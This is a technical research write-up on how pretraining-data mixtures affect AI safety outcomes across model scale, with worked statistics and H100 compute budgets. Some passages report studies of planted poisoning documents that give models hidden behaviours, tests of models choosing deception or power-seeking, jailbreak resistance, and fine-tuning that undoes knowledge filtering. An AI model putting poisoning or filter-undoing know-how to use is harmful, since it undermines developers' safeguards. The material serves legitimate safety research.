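To compare the early and late models fairly, only the comments counted towards the loss when the late model saw the annotated documents again in midtraining. Both models therefore learned to predict exactly the same tokens, at different times. But the late model saw the annotated documents twice, and its last stage took nearly three times as many steps because each document filled a whole training window, however short it was.

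After identical post-training, the models took three kinds of test. In the first, they faced moral dilemmas in which an AI can take a risky action, such as deceiving people or seeking power. In the second, they chose which of four actions complied with the constitution, and this test included a set of 217 hard questions. In the third, they faced jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. The table shows how much better the early model did than the late one.

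| Outcome | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices avoided | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Hard constitution questions | about 7 points | 14 points |
| All constitution questions | about 9 points | similar |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | level or slightly behind | level or slightly behind |

Results from the smaller models alone would have suggested that early comments have little effect on risky choices. All five versions chose the risky action between 62.7% and 67.0% of the time, and the early model's lead over the ordinary one was 2 points, compared with 18 at the larger scale. For jailbreaks, however, the small-model results would have predicted the effect at the larger scale roughly correctly. A single correction factor for scale would therefore have been wrong for at least one of these outcomes.

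The effect may have grown partly because larger models understand more of the dilemmas. Suppose that early comments cut risky choices by 20 points on the dilemmas a model understands and have no effect on the rest. A model that understands 20% of the dilemmas would show an effect of 4 points, and one that understands 95% would show 19, even though the comments had changed both models' values equally. The results on the hard constitution questions fit this explanation, since four of the five versions at the smaller scale scored between 27% and 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

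### Why two scales cannot fix a trend

Results at only two compute levels fit many curves, which give different predictions for a much larger model. The larger runs used about nine times the compute of the smaller ones. If the effect on risky choices rises by the same number of points with every ninefold increase, it will reach 34 points after the next one. If it grows by the same factor each time, it will reach 90. If it is close to a ceiling of 20, it will barely change.

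The cause of the growth is also unclear because model size and training length changed together. The larger models had 1.8 times the parameters and five times the tokens, so tokens per parameter rose from about 59 to 167. Assuming the effect grows with the logarithm of its cause, the predicted effect for a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the same 500 billion tokens is about 80 points if size caused all the growth, but still 19 if training length did. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens would help separate the two causes.

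The number of comments also changed. The smaller models were trained on 10 million annotated documents and the larger ones on 51.4 million, so the share stayed about the same while the count rose fivefold. The two sizes also had slightly different architectures.

Random variation between runs adds more doubt. Minder and colleagues trained each version once, and their intervals cover only the choice of test questions. The growth from 4 to 19 points is calculated from four models' scores, so if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, its standard error is 3 × √4 = 6 points. The growth of 15 points is 2.5 standard errors, which is reasonably strong evidence, but the growth of 7 points on the hard questions is only 1.2 standard errors. The early-and-late model also did well at the larger scale, but this is weak confirmation because it continued from the early model's pretraining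 run. The late model likewise continued from the ordinary model's run.

The effect on risky choices also depended on post-training. Before post-training, the larger early model was only 2.8 points better than the ordinary one. The gap grew to 18 points after post-training on answers written in the style of the comments. Post-training on the same prompts with their original answers gave the early model no special benefit. A trend measured with one post-training recipe may not hold for a large model that gets another. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that earlier work, including Tice and colleagues', did not test whether the effects of such data changes persist through the post-training of frontier reasoning models.

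### Filtering across a range of sizes

Rathi and Radford offer a better-supported trend, though for knowledge rather than values. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on text with the medical content removed, increasing the number of tokens in proportion to the parameters. At each size, they estimated the compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical text. The slowdown is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by that estimate.

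The slowdown grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30-fold for models whose filter removed whole documents and more than 7,000-fold for those whose filter removed individual tokens. A power law explains how it can grow so large. If, for example, medical loss fell as compute to the power −0.05 without filtering and −0.025 with it, the slowdown would rise tenfold for every hundredfold increase in compute.

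A slowdown of 7,000 is a smaller effect than it sounds, because with an exponent of −0.05, using 7,000 times less compute raises the loss by 56%. The 7,000 figure probably also relies on extrapolation. If compute rises with the square of model size, the largest model used about 870 times as much compute as the smallest, so a slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model much smaller than any in the experiment.

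Filtering became more effective with scale when measured by loss, but less effective when measured by the compute an attacker would need to undo it, relative to pretraining compute. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered ones, and larger models needed less of this fine-tuning as a proportion of their pretraining compute. Filtering was still harder to undo than a leading method for removing knowledge after training. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing that method took 13 times fewer tokens than undoing token removal.

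The trend in behaviour is unknown, because only the largest models could answer medical questions well enough for a comparison. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend in loss could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter missed or from documents it finds with a search tool. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

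### Does the share matter, or the number of documents?

Harmful documents that a filter misses complicate any extrapolation to a larger model. If a filter misses 1% of the harmful documents, that share stays the same in a corpus ten times larger, but the number of missed documents rises tenfold. Whether the larger model is more at risk depends on whether the share or the number of missed documents drives the effect.

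Suppose that in a run of 20 billion tokens, 1,000-token documents produce an effect of 5 points when they make up 0.1% of the tokens, 20 points at 1% and 30 points at 10%. A 1% share is 200,000 documents. The table shows what the two hypotheses predict for a run of 200 billion tokens, assuming that nothing else about scale matters.

| Design of the larger run | Documents | Prediction if share matters | Prediction if count matters |
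|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the share at 1% | 2 million | 20 points | 30 points |
| Keep the count, so the share falls to 0.1% | 200,000 | 5 points | 20 points |

In this example, the hypotheses' predictions differ by 10 points when the share is fixed, as in most mixture experiments, and by 15 when the count is fixed. It is therefore worth training at least one larger model with the count fixed.

The best evidence that the effect depends on the number of documents, rather than their share of the training data, comes from poisoning attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted malicious documents in pretraining data to give models a hidden behaviour. The number needed stayed nearly constant for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, so the share needed fell roughly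 40-fold. An experimenter who assumed that the effect depends on share would have badly underestimated the risk to the largest model.

For other kinds of learning, the number of times an example appears in training isn't enough to predict whether a model learns it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and tested how many of the biographical facts they memorised. A 410-million-parameter model reached about 80% accuracy when biographies made up 40% of its text and each appeared about 100 times. When the share was 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after longer training raised the number of appearances to about 200. A 70-million-parameter model also failed at a 20% share, after about 3,000 appearances.

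Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for capacity. A small model lowers its loss most by using its limited capacity on web text until the biographies are common enough to be worth learning. Larger models have spare capacity, so they start memorising at a lower share of biographies, and this threshold falls as a power of model size. A share that has no effect on a small model can therefore have a large effect on a bigger one.

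The findings may differ because a hidden behaviour is one simple rule that every planted document repeats, while 320,000 biographies hold more than a million separate facts. Gu and colleagues found that models memorised more when given a random subset of the biographies, so that each one appeared more often. It is not known whether toxicity or misaligned choices are more like the single rule or the separate facts. Documents about AI behaving well might teach one general rule or many separate lessons about particular situations.

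A fit can estimate the answer instead of assuming it. If *p* is the share and *D* the number of tokens, let the effect depend on the dose

*p* × *D*^κ

Only the share matters when κ is 0, and only the count matters when κ is 1. When κ is 0.5, a run ten times as long with the same share has 3.2 times the effective dose. Estimating κ requires runs of different lengths at the same model size, with several shares at each length. Loss may also depend on both the share and the count, as it does in Dai and Zheng's formula.

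### Designing an extrapolation test

A sound test requires training models of at least three or four sizes on the same mixtures, to show whether the trend in the effect curves with scale. The number of tokens per parameter should stay fixed at the ratio planned for the large model, so that scale is a single variable. The series should begin at the smallest size that can pass the comprehension questions, since including a model that scores at chance on them would make the effect seem to grow faster with scale than it does. Every size also needs the same post-training.

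The function to fit needs an interaction between mixture and scale. For two mixtures, it can be as simple as

*y* = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*s* + β₃*xs*

where *x* is 0 for the baseline mixture and 1 for the other, and *s* is the number of times the model has doubled in size from the smallest. The effect of the mixture at scale *s* is β₁ + β₃*s*. Leaving out the last term would assume that the effect is the same at every scale, as the additive law does.

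Suppose an experimenter trains two models on each mixture at each of four sizes, with 20 tokens per parameter, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Parameters | Tokens | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 6 points |
| 200 million | 4 billion | 8 points |
| 400 million | 8 billion | 9 points |
| 800 million | 16 billion | 13 points |

Each measured effect has a standard error of 3 points. The fitted line is 5.7 + 2.2*s*, so for a model of 3.2 billion parameters, five doublings from the smallest, it predicts an effect of 16.7 points. The standard error of that prediction is

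3 × √(1/4 + 3.5²/5) = 4.9

because the target is 3.5 doublings from the middle of the data. Comparing one large run of each mixture adds a standard error of 3 × √2 = 4.2. Together they give 6.5, and a 95% interval from 4 to 29 points.

If the effect doesn't depend on scale, the best prediction is the average of the four results, 9 points, with an interval from 0 to 18. The slope of 2.2 is only 1.6 times its standard error, so the small runs don't rule out a constant effect. The larger pair may not distinguish the two predictions either, since a result of 12 points would fit both. It is better to discover this before training the large models. Doubling the small runs would narrow the first interval from about ±12.7 points to ±10.8, and repeating the large runs would narrow it further.

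These intervals assume that the effect changes by the same number of points with each doubling of model size. A quick test of this assumption is to fit a line to the three smaller sizes and use it to predict the effect at the fourth. Here the line predicts 10.7 points at 800 million parameters, and the measured effect is 13, a difference well within the noise. The choice of unit also matters, because an effect that is constant in log-odds will seem to shrink in percentage points if larger models start with lower rates.

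Before training the larger models, the experimenter should register the prediction, its interval and the unit, along with the main rival predictions, such as a constant effect or an effect that follows the document count. The report should also state how far the prediction extrapolates. The extrapolation in this example is a factor of 4 in parameters and 16 in compute, so a successful prediction is only weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger.

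## What does a run cost, and how should a budget be divided?

The compute needed for a pretraining run depends mostly on the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A budget of 20,000 H100-hours can train one model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, or 44 smaller models to measure how a property changes with the mixture. Pretraining isn't always the largest part of the budget. In one study, writing the synthetic text took twice as many hours as a full pretraining run.

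### From parameters and tokens to hours

The usual estimate of training compute, counted in single additions and multiplications, is

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when training works out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens therefore needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

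At its peak, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format common in pretraining, or 3.56 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Real runs are slower because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. If *u* is the utilisation, the fraction of the peak that a run achieves, then

H100-hours = 6*ND* / (3.56 × 10¹⁸ × *u*)

The example takes 84 hours at 40% utilisation and 169 at 20%.

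For Tice and colleagues' models, the formula gives 2.28 × 10²² operations, or 6,400 hours at the chip's peak. They report about 20,000 hours per run, which implies a utilisation of 32%. But they also report a training speed of 449 trillion operations a second, or 45% of the peak. At that speed, pretraining and midtraining would take 14,100 hours, and post-training on about 4 billion tokens would add 100 hours. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from interruptions and from attention. The formula leaves out attention, which takes more compute on longer texts. Budgeting from the total hours of a similar past run is therefore safer than budgeting from its training speed.

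The table shows the formula's results for several designs. Minder et al. and Tice et al. used GH200 chips, which contain a GPU of the same generation as the H100, so the table counts each GH200-hour as one H100-hour.

| Design | Parameters and tokens per model | H100-hours | Utilisation | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, all 12 runs | 1 billion, 20–26 billion | at most 2,304 | about 23% | at most $6,300 |
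| Tice and colleagues, one run | 6.9 billion, 550 billion | about 20,000 | 32% | $55,000 |
| Minder and colleagues, one small run | 1.7 billion, 100 billion | 790 | 36% | $2,200 |
| Minder and colleagues, one large run | 3 billion, 500 billion | 6,300 | 40% | $17,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, 75 proxy models | 30 million, 3 billion | about 30–110 | 10–40% (assumed) | $80–$310 |

The 23% figure assumes that the longest 4chan run took the full 12 hours on 16 chips, the maximum Li's team reports. The 75 proxy models together need only 7% of the compute of one 1-billion-parameter run on 100 billion tokens, but the hours they need are uncertain because very small models tend to use a large chip inefficiently.

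Rental prices have risen since some of these studies. Tice's team assumed $1.75 an hour, or $35,000 per model. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports mid-October prices of $2.74, from an index of actual transactions, and $3.53, the median of 36 advertised rates. The same model would cost about $55,000 at the first price and $71,000 at the second.

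*B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that H100 prices rose again in the last week of November and lists Nvidia's newer B200 at $9.52 an hour. At that price, a B200 would have to train about 3.5 times as fast as an H100 rented at $2.74 an hour for a run to cost the same.

### What the pretraining estimate leaves out

Generating synthetic text can take more compute than training a model on it. Minder's team spent about 13,000 hours generating comments for 51.4 million documents, while a full run of the larger model took 6,300. Sorting documents by safety took another 579 hours, and writing the post-training answers took 160. The pilot, on 10 million documents, took 2,631 hours, more than three full runs of the smaller model, and the team repeated it several times to test other kinds of comment.

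The choice of generator affects the budget for synthetic text more than almost any other decision. Minder's team estimated that generating a planned set of 102 million documents would take between 10,800 and 1.7 million hours, depending on the generator. Better server settings and a revised prompt cut the estimate for the model they chose from 37,500 to 21,900 hours. The text only has to be generated once, so the generation time per run falls when more models are trained on it. The 4chan study avoided this step by using an existing archive.

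Post-training takes little compute for one model, but the total adds up across dozens. At 23% utilisation, training on 4 billion tokens takes about 30 hours for a 1-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 3-billion-parameter one. Minder's team used 145 million tokens, which would take a small fraction of that time.

Testing can also take longer than expected, because the judge is often much larger than the models it scores. A model uses about 2 operations per parameter to read each token. Chang and colleagues' jailbreak test produced 64,240 answers per model. If each answer and its prompt total 500 tokens, a judge with 70 billion parameters needs about 3 hours to score them at 40% utilisation. Testing 44 models before and after post-training, each without steering and at three steering strengths, requires 352 rounds of scoring, or about 1,100 hours. Sampling 4 answers per prompt instead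 of 20 reduces this to about 220 hours.

The budget should also cover tuning and failed runs, like the two outliers in the PolyPythias collection. Checking whether the learning rate changes the ranking of the mixtures takes four extra runs, which would use up to 768 hours at the size of the 4chan models. For a model with 150 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens, the same check takes about 30 hours, even at 10% utilisation.

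### Dividing 20,000 H100-hours

Suppose an experimenter with 20,000 hours wants to know how toxic text affects toxicity after post-training. One option is a single 6.9-billion-parameter model. The other is to train many smaller models at two sizes, with six seeds per share at the smaller size, enough to detect a difference of about 5 points:

| Item | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Six toxic shares, six seeds each, at 1 billion parameters | 6,900 |
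| Two of those shares, four seeds each, at 3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens | 10,800 |
| Post-training all 44 models on 4 billion tokens | 1,800 |
| Judging, with 4 answers per prompt | 200 |
| Reserve | 300 |

The single large model can't show the effect of toxic text without a second model to compare it with. That could be a public model, such as the unfiltered one from Tice's team, if the two matched in everything but the mixture. With one run on each side and a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, and it wouldn't measure the effect of any share of toxic text between those two. The large model's advantage is that it can understand scenario questions that smaller ones may fail.

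The 44 smaller models support a curve over six shares, with 30 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise between runs. Under the same assumption about noise, the plan can detect a difference of 4.9 points between two shares at the smaller size and 5.9 points at the larger. To test whether the effect changes with scale, the experimenter subtracts one effect from the other. The standard error of that result is

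3 × √(2/6 + 2/4) = 2.7 points

so the plan can detect a change of about 7.7 points. This is enough to catch growth like the rise from 4 to 19 points that Minder's team found. But two sizes can't show whether the growth will continue, and neither size may be large enough to measure misaligned choices.

The reserve covers one failed run at 1 billion parameters but is too small to cover one at 3 billion, which takes about 1,350 hours. Dropping one of the six seeds at 1 billion would raise the reserve to about 1,600 hours and increase the smallest detectable difference at that size only from 4.9 to 5.3 points.

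There is a simple rule for splitting runs between sizes when the aim is to compare effects across them. If a run at size *i* costs *c*ᵢ and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σᵢ, the most precise comparison for a given budget has

*n*ᵢ proportional to σᵢ / √*c*ᵢ

The larger runs cost seven times as much as the small ones here, so if both are equally noisy, each share should get about 2.6 small runs for every large one. The plan has 1.5, but moving to 2.6 would reduce the standard error only from 2.74 to 2.66 points, so the exact ratio matters little.

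The same reasoning applies to post-training seeds. If pretraining takes 192 hours and post-training 30, the best number of post-training seeds per base model is

(σ_P / σ_B) × √(192 / 30)

With Chang and colleagues' estimates of 2.1 points for post-training noise and 2.7 for pretraining noise, this comes to 2.0. For a fixed budget, using two post-training seeds per base model and slightly fewer base models would lower the variance by about 8%. If post-training were much shorter, more seeds would be worthwhile.

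Making the training code faster would help more than any of these adjustments. The plan assumes a utilisation of about 23%, based on the 4chan runs. At the speed Minder's team reached, the eight larger runs would take about 6,000 hours instead of 10,800. If every run reached 40% utilisation, pretraining all 44 models would take about 10,000 hours instead of 17,700.

### Branching from a shared checkpoint

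When mixtures differ only late in training, several models can share the earlier part. Minder's team did this for the two versions that received comments in a separate midtraining stage. Each continued from a checkpoint saved just before the final tenth of an existing run, and took another 1,900 hours at the larger size. All five versions together took about 22,700 hours, while training each one from the start would have taken about 34,000. The saving could have been larger, since an ordinary final tenth takes about 630 hours and much of the 1,900 went on padding around short documents.

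The toxicity plan could use the same method. The experimenter would train six models on clean text with different seeds, stop each after 90% of the run, and continue each one on all six mixtures:

6 × 0.9 × 192 + 36 × 0.1 × 192 = 1,728 hours

This is a quarter of the 6,912 hours needed for 36 separate runs. Using a single early run would take even fewer hours, but the results might hold only for that checkpoint.

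Branching also limits the dose. If toxic text appears only in the final tenth of a run, a dose of 10% of the whole run would fill that tenth entirely. A dose of 1% of the whole run is more practical, since it would make up 10% of the final tenth.

The larger problem is that text added late may not have the same effect as text spread through the whole run. Midtraining uses only an eleventh of the tokens in Tice's runs, so a midtraining-only model would take roughly 1,800 hours to train instead of 20,000. But this shortcut would have given the wrong sign for the effect of misalignment documents after post-training. In Minder's models, however, late comments protected against jailbreaks at least as well as early ones.

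Late insertion is therefore a sound way to save compute when the developer also plans to add the data late. Otherwise, the experimenter should first run full training on at least one pair of mixtures, with enough seeds to check whether late insertion gives the same result.

### Reusing earlier mixtures

Developers keep adding, removing and revising datasets, and repeating a full set of trial runs after each change is expensive. Chen's team developed mixture reuse, which keeps the proportions among the unchanged domains and treats them as a single domain. Developers then need new trials only to find that combined domain's share and the shares of the domains that changed.

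For example, suppose the earlier mixture was 70% web text, 20% code and 10% reference works, and the developer adds forum text. If a new trial gives forum text 5%, the other domains keep their relative proportions and become 66.5%, 19% and 9.5% of the mixture. By the rule of three runs per domain plus three, this takes 9 runs instead of 15, because the three earlier domains count as one.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on five successive changes, ending with 64 domains. The table shows the improvement over using the natural proportions.

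| Method | Trial runs | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| New trials for every domain after each change | 832 | 12.2% |
| Reusing all unchanged proportions | 216 | 11.6% |
| Reusing most of them | 272 | 12.0% |
| Reusing old trial results where possible | 268 | 11.4% |

Reusing all the unchanged proportions gave 95% of the full method's gain with 74% fewer runs. When the full method was limited to a similar number of runs, its improvement was only 10.8%, so reuse was the better choice on a small budget.

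The method assumes that the best proportions among the old domains barely change when new ones are added. Chen's team proved that the loss from reusing the old proportions is at most a constant times two quantities. The first is the distance between the old proportions and the new best ones. The second is the "coupling", the degree to which the reused and recalculated domains affect the same tasks. Coupling was high when the team added a collection of code, because the web data already had a topic on software development. Recalculating that topic's share along with the new code's share improved the result.

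Toxic text is probably highly coupled with web topics that already contain political arguments and insults. An experimenter who freezes the web proportions can measure the effect of forum text only for that web mixture. That may be all a developer needs, but it doesn't show how the effect changes with the rest of the data. Reuse is also designed to find a good mixture, and Chen's team tested it only on capability.

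### Using models that already exist

Public collections of models can replace new pretraining runs. Training one 1-billion-parameter model on each of the 25 DataDecide recipes, at 100 tokens per parameter and 40% utilisation, would take about 10,500 H100-hours. An experimenter who reuses these models, as Chang and colleagues did, needs compute only for post-training and testing. The PolyPythias models can give an early estimate of how much results on a new safety test vary between seeds.

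This works if the collection varies the data in the way the experimenter needs. DataDecide's recipes differ in their sources and filters, so they can show whether the choice of recipe matters, but they don't vary the share of toxic data while holding everything else fixed.

Public checkpoints are also useful for late changes. Minder's team released checkpoints from their pretraining runs. If an experimenter starts from one saved before the final tenth of pretraining, 20,000 hours would be enough to train about 31 versions of that last stage at 3 billion parameters, not counting post-training and testing. Each model would have been trained on 500 billion tokens, far more than in the 44-model plan, but the versions would come from only one or two original runs.

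### Stopping early

Stopping a run once the models' scores settle saves compute. Tice and colleagues tested their base models every 2,000 steps of midtraining, or about 8.4 billion tokens, and found that most reached their final misalignment rates fairly early. Stopping after the first 2,000 midtraining steps would cut the training in a midtraining-only experiment by about five sixths, but it would save less than 8% of the compute for a model trained from the start, because pretraining takes most of it.

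Scores can be misleading if a run stops before they settle. Tice's team gave one model misalignment documents throughout training, and its misalignment rate fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of those documents hadn't changed. The team couldn't explain the fall. The models also first practised multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so an early score may partly reflect how well a model has learned the format.

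An unfinished run also has a higher learning rate than a finished one. Minder's team used a schedule that holds the rate constant for most of training and lowers it to zero over the last tenth. With this schedule, the experimenter can save a checkpoint at any point in the constant phase and finish a model from it by adding a short stage that lowers the rate to zero. For example, finishing models at 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens from one run takes 21.5 billion tokens of training, compared with 35 billion for three separate runs. The experimenter can use these models to test whether an effect grows with training length, although they share a seed and so aren't independent.

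A search for the best mixture can also save compute by stopping the runs that look worst. This works poorly for mapping how mixtures affect a property, because the bad mixtures would get less training than the good ones, and the fitted surface would combine the effects of mixture and training length. If the budget runs short, it is better to shorten every run equally or train fewer mixtures.
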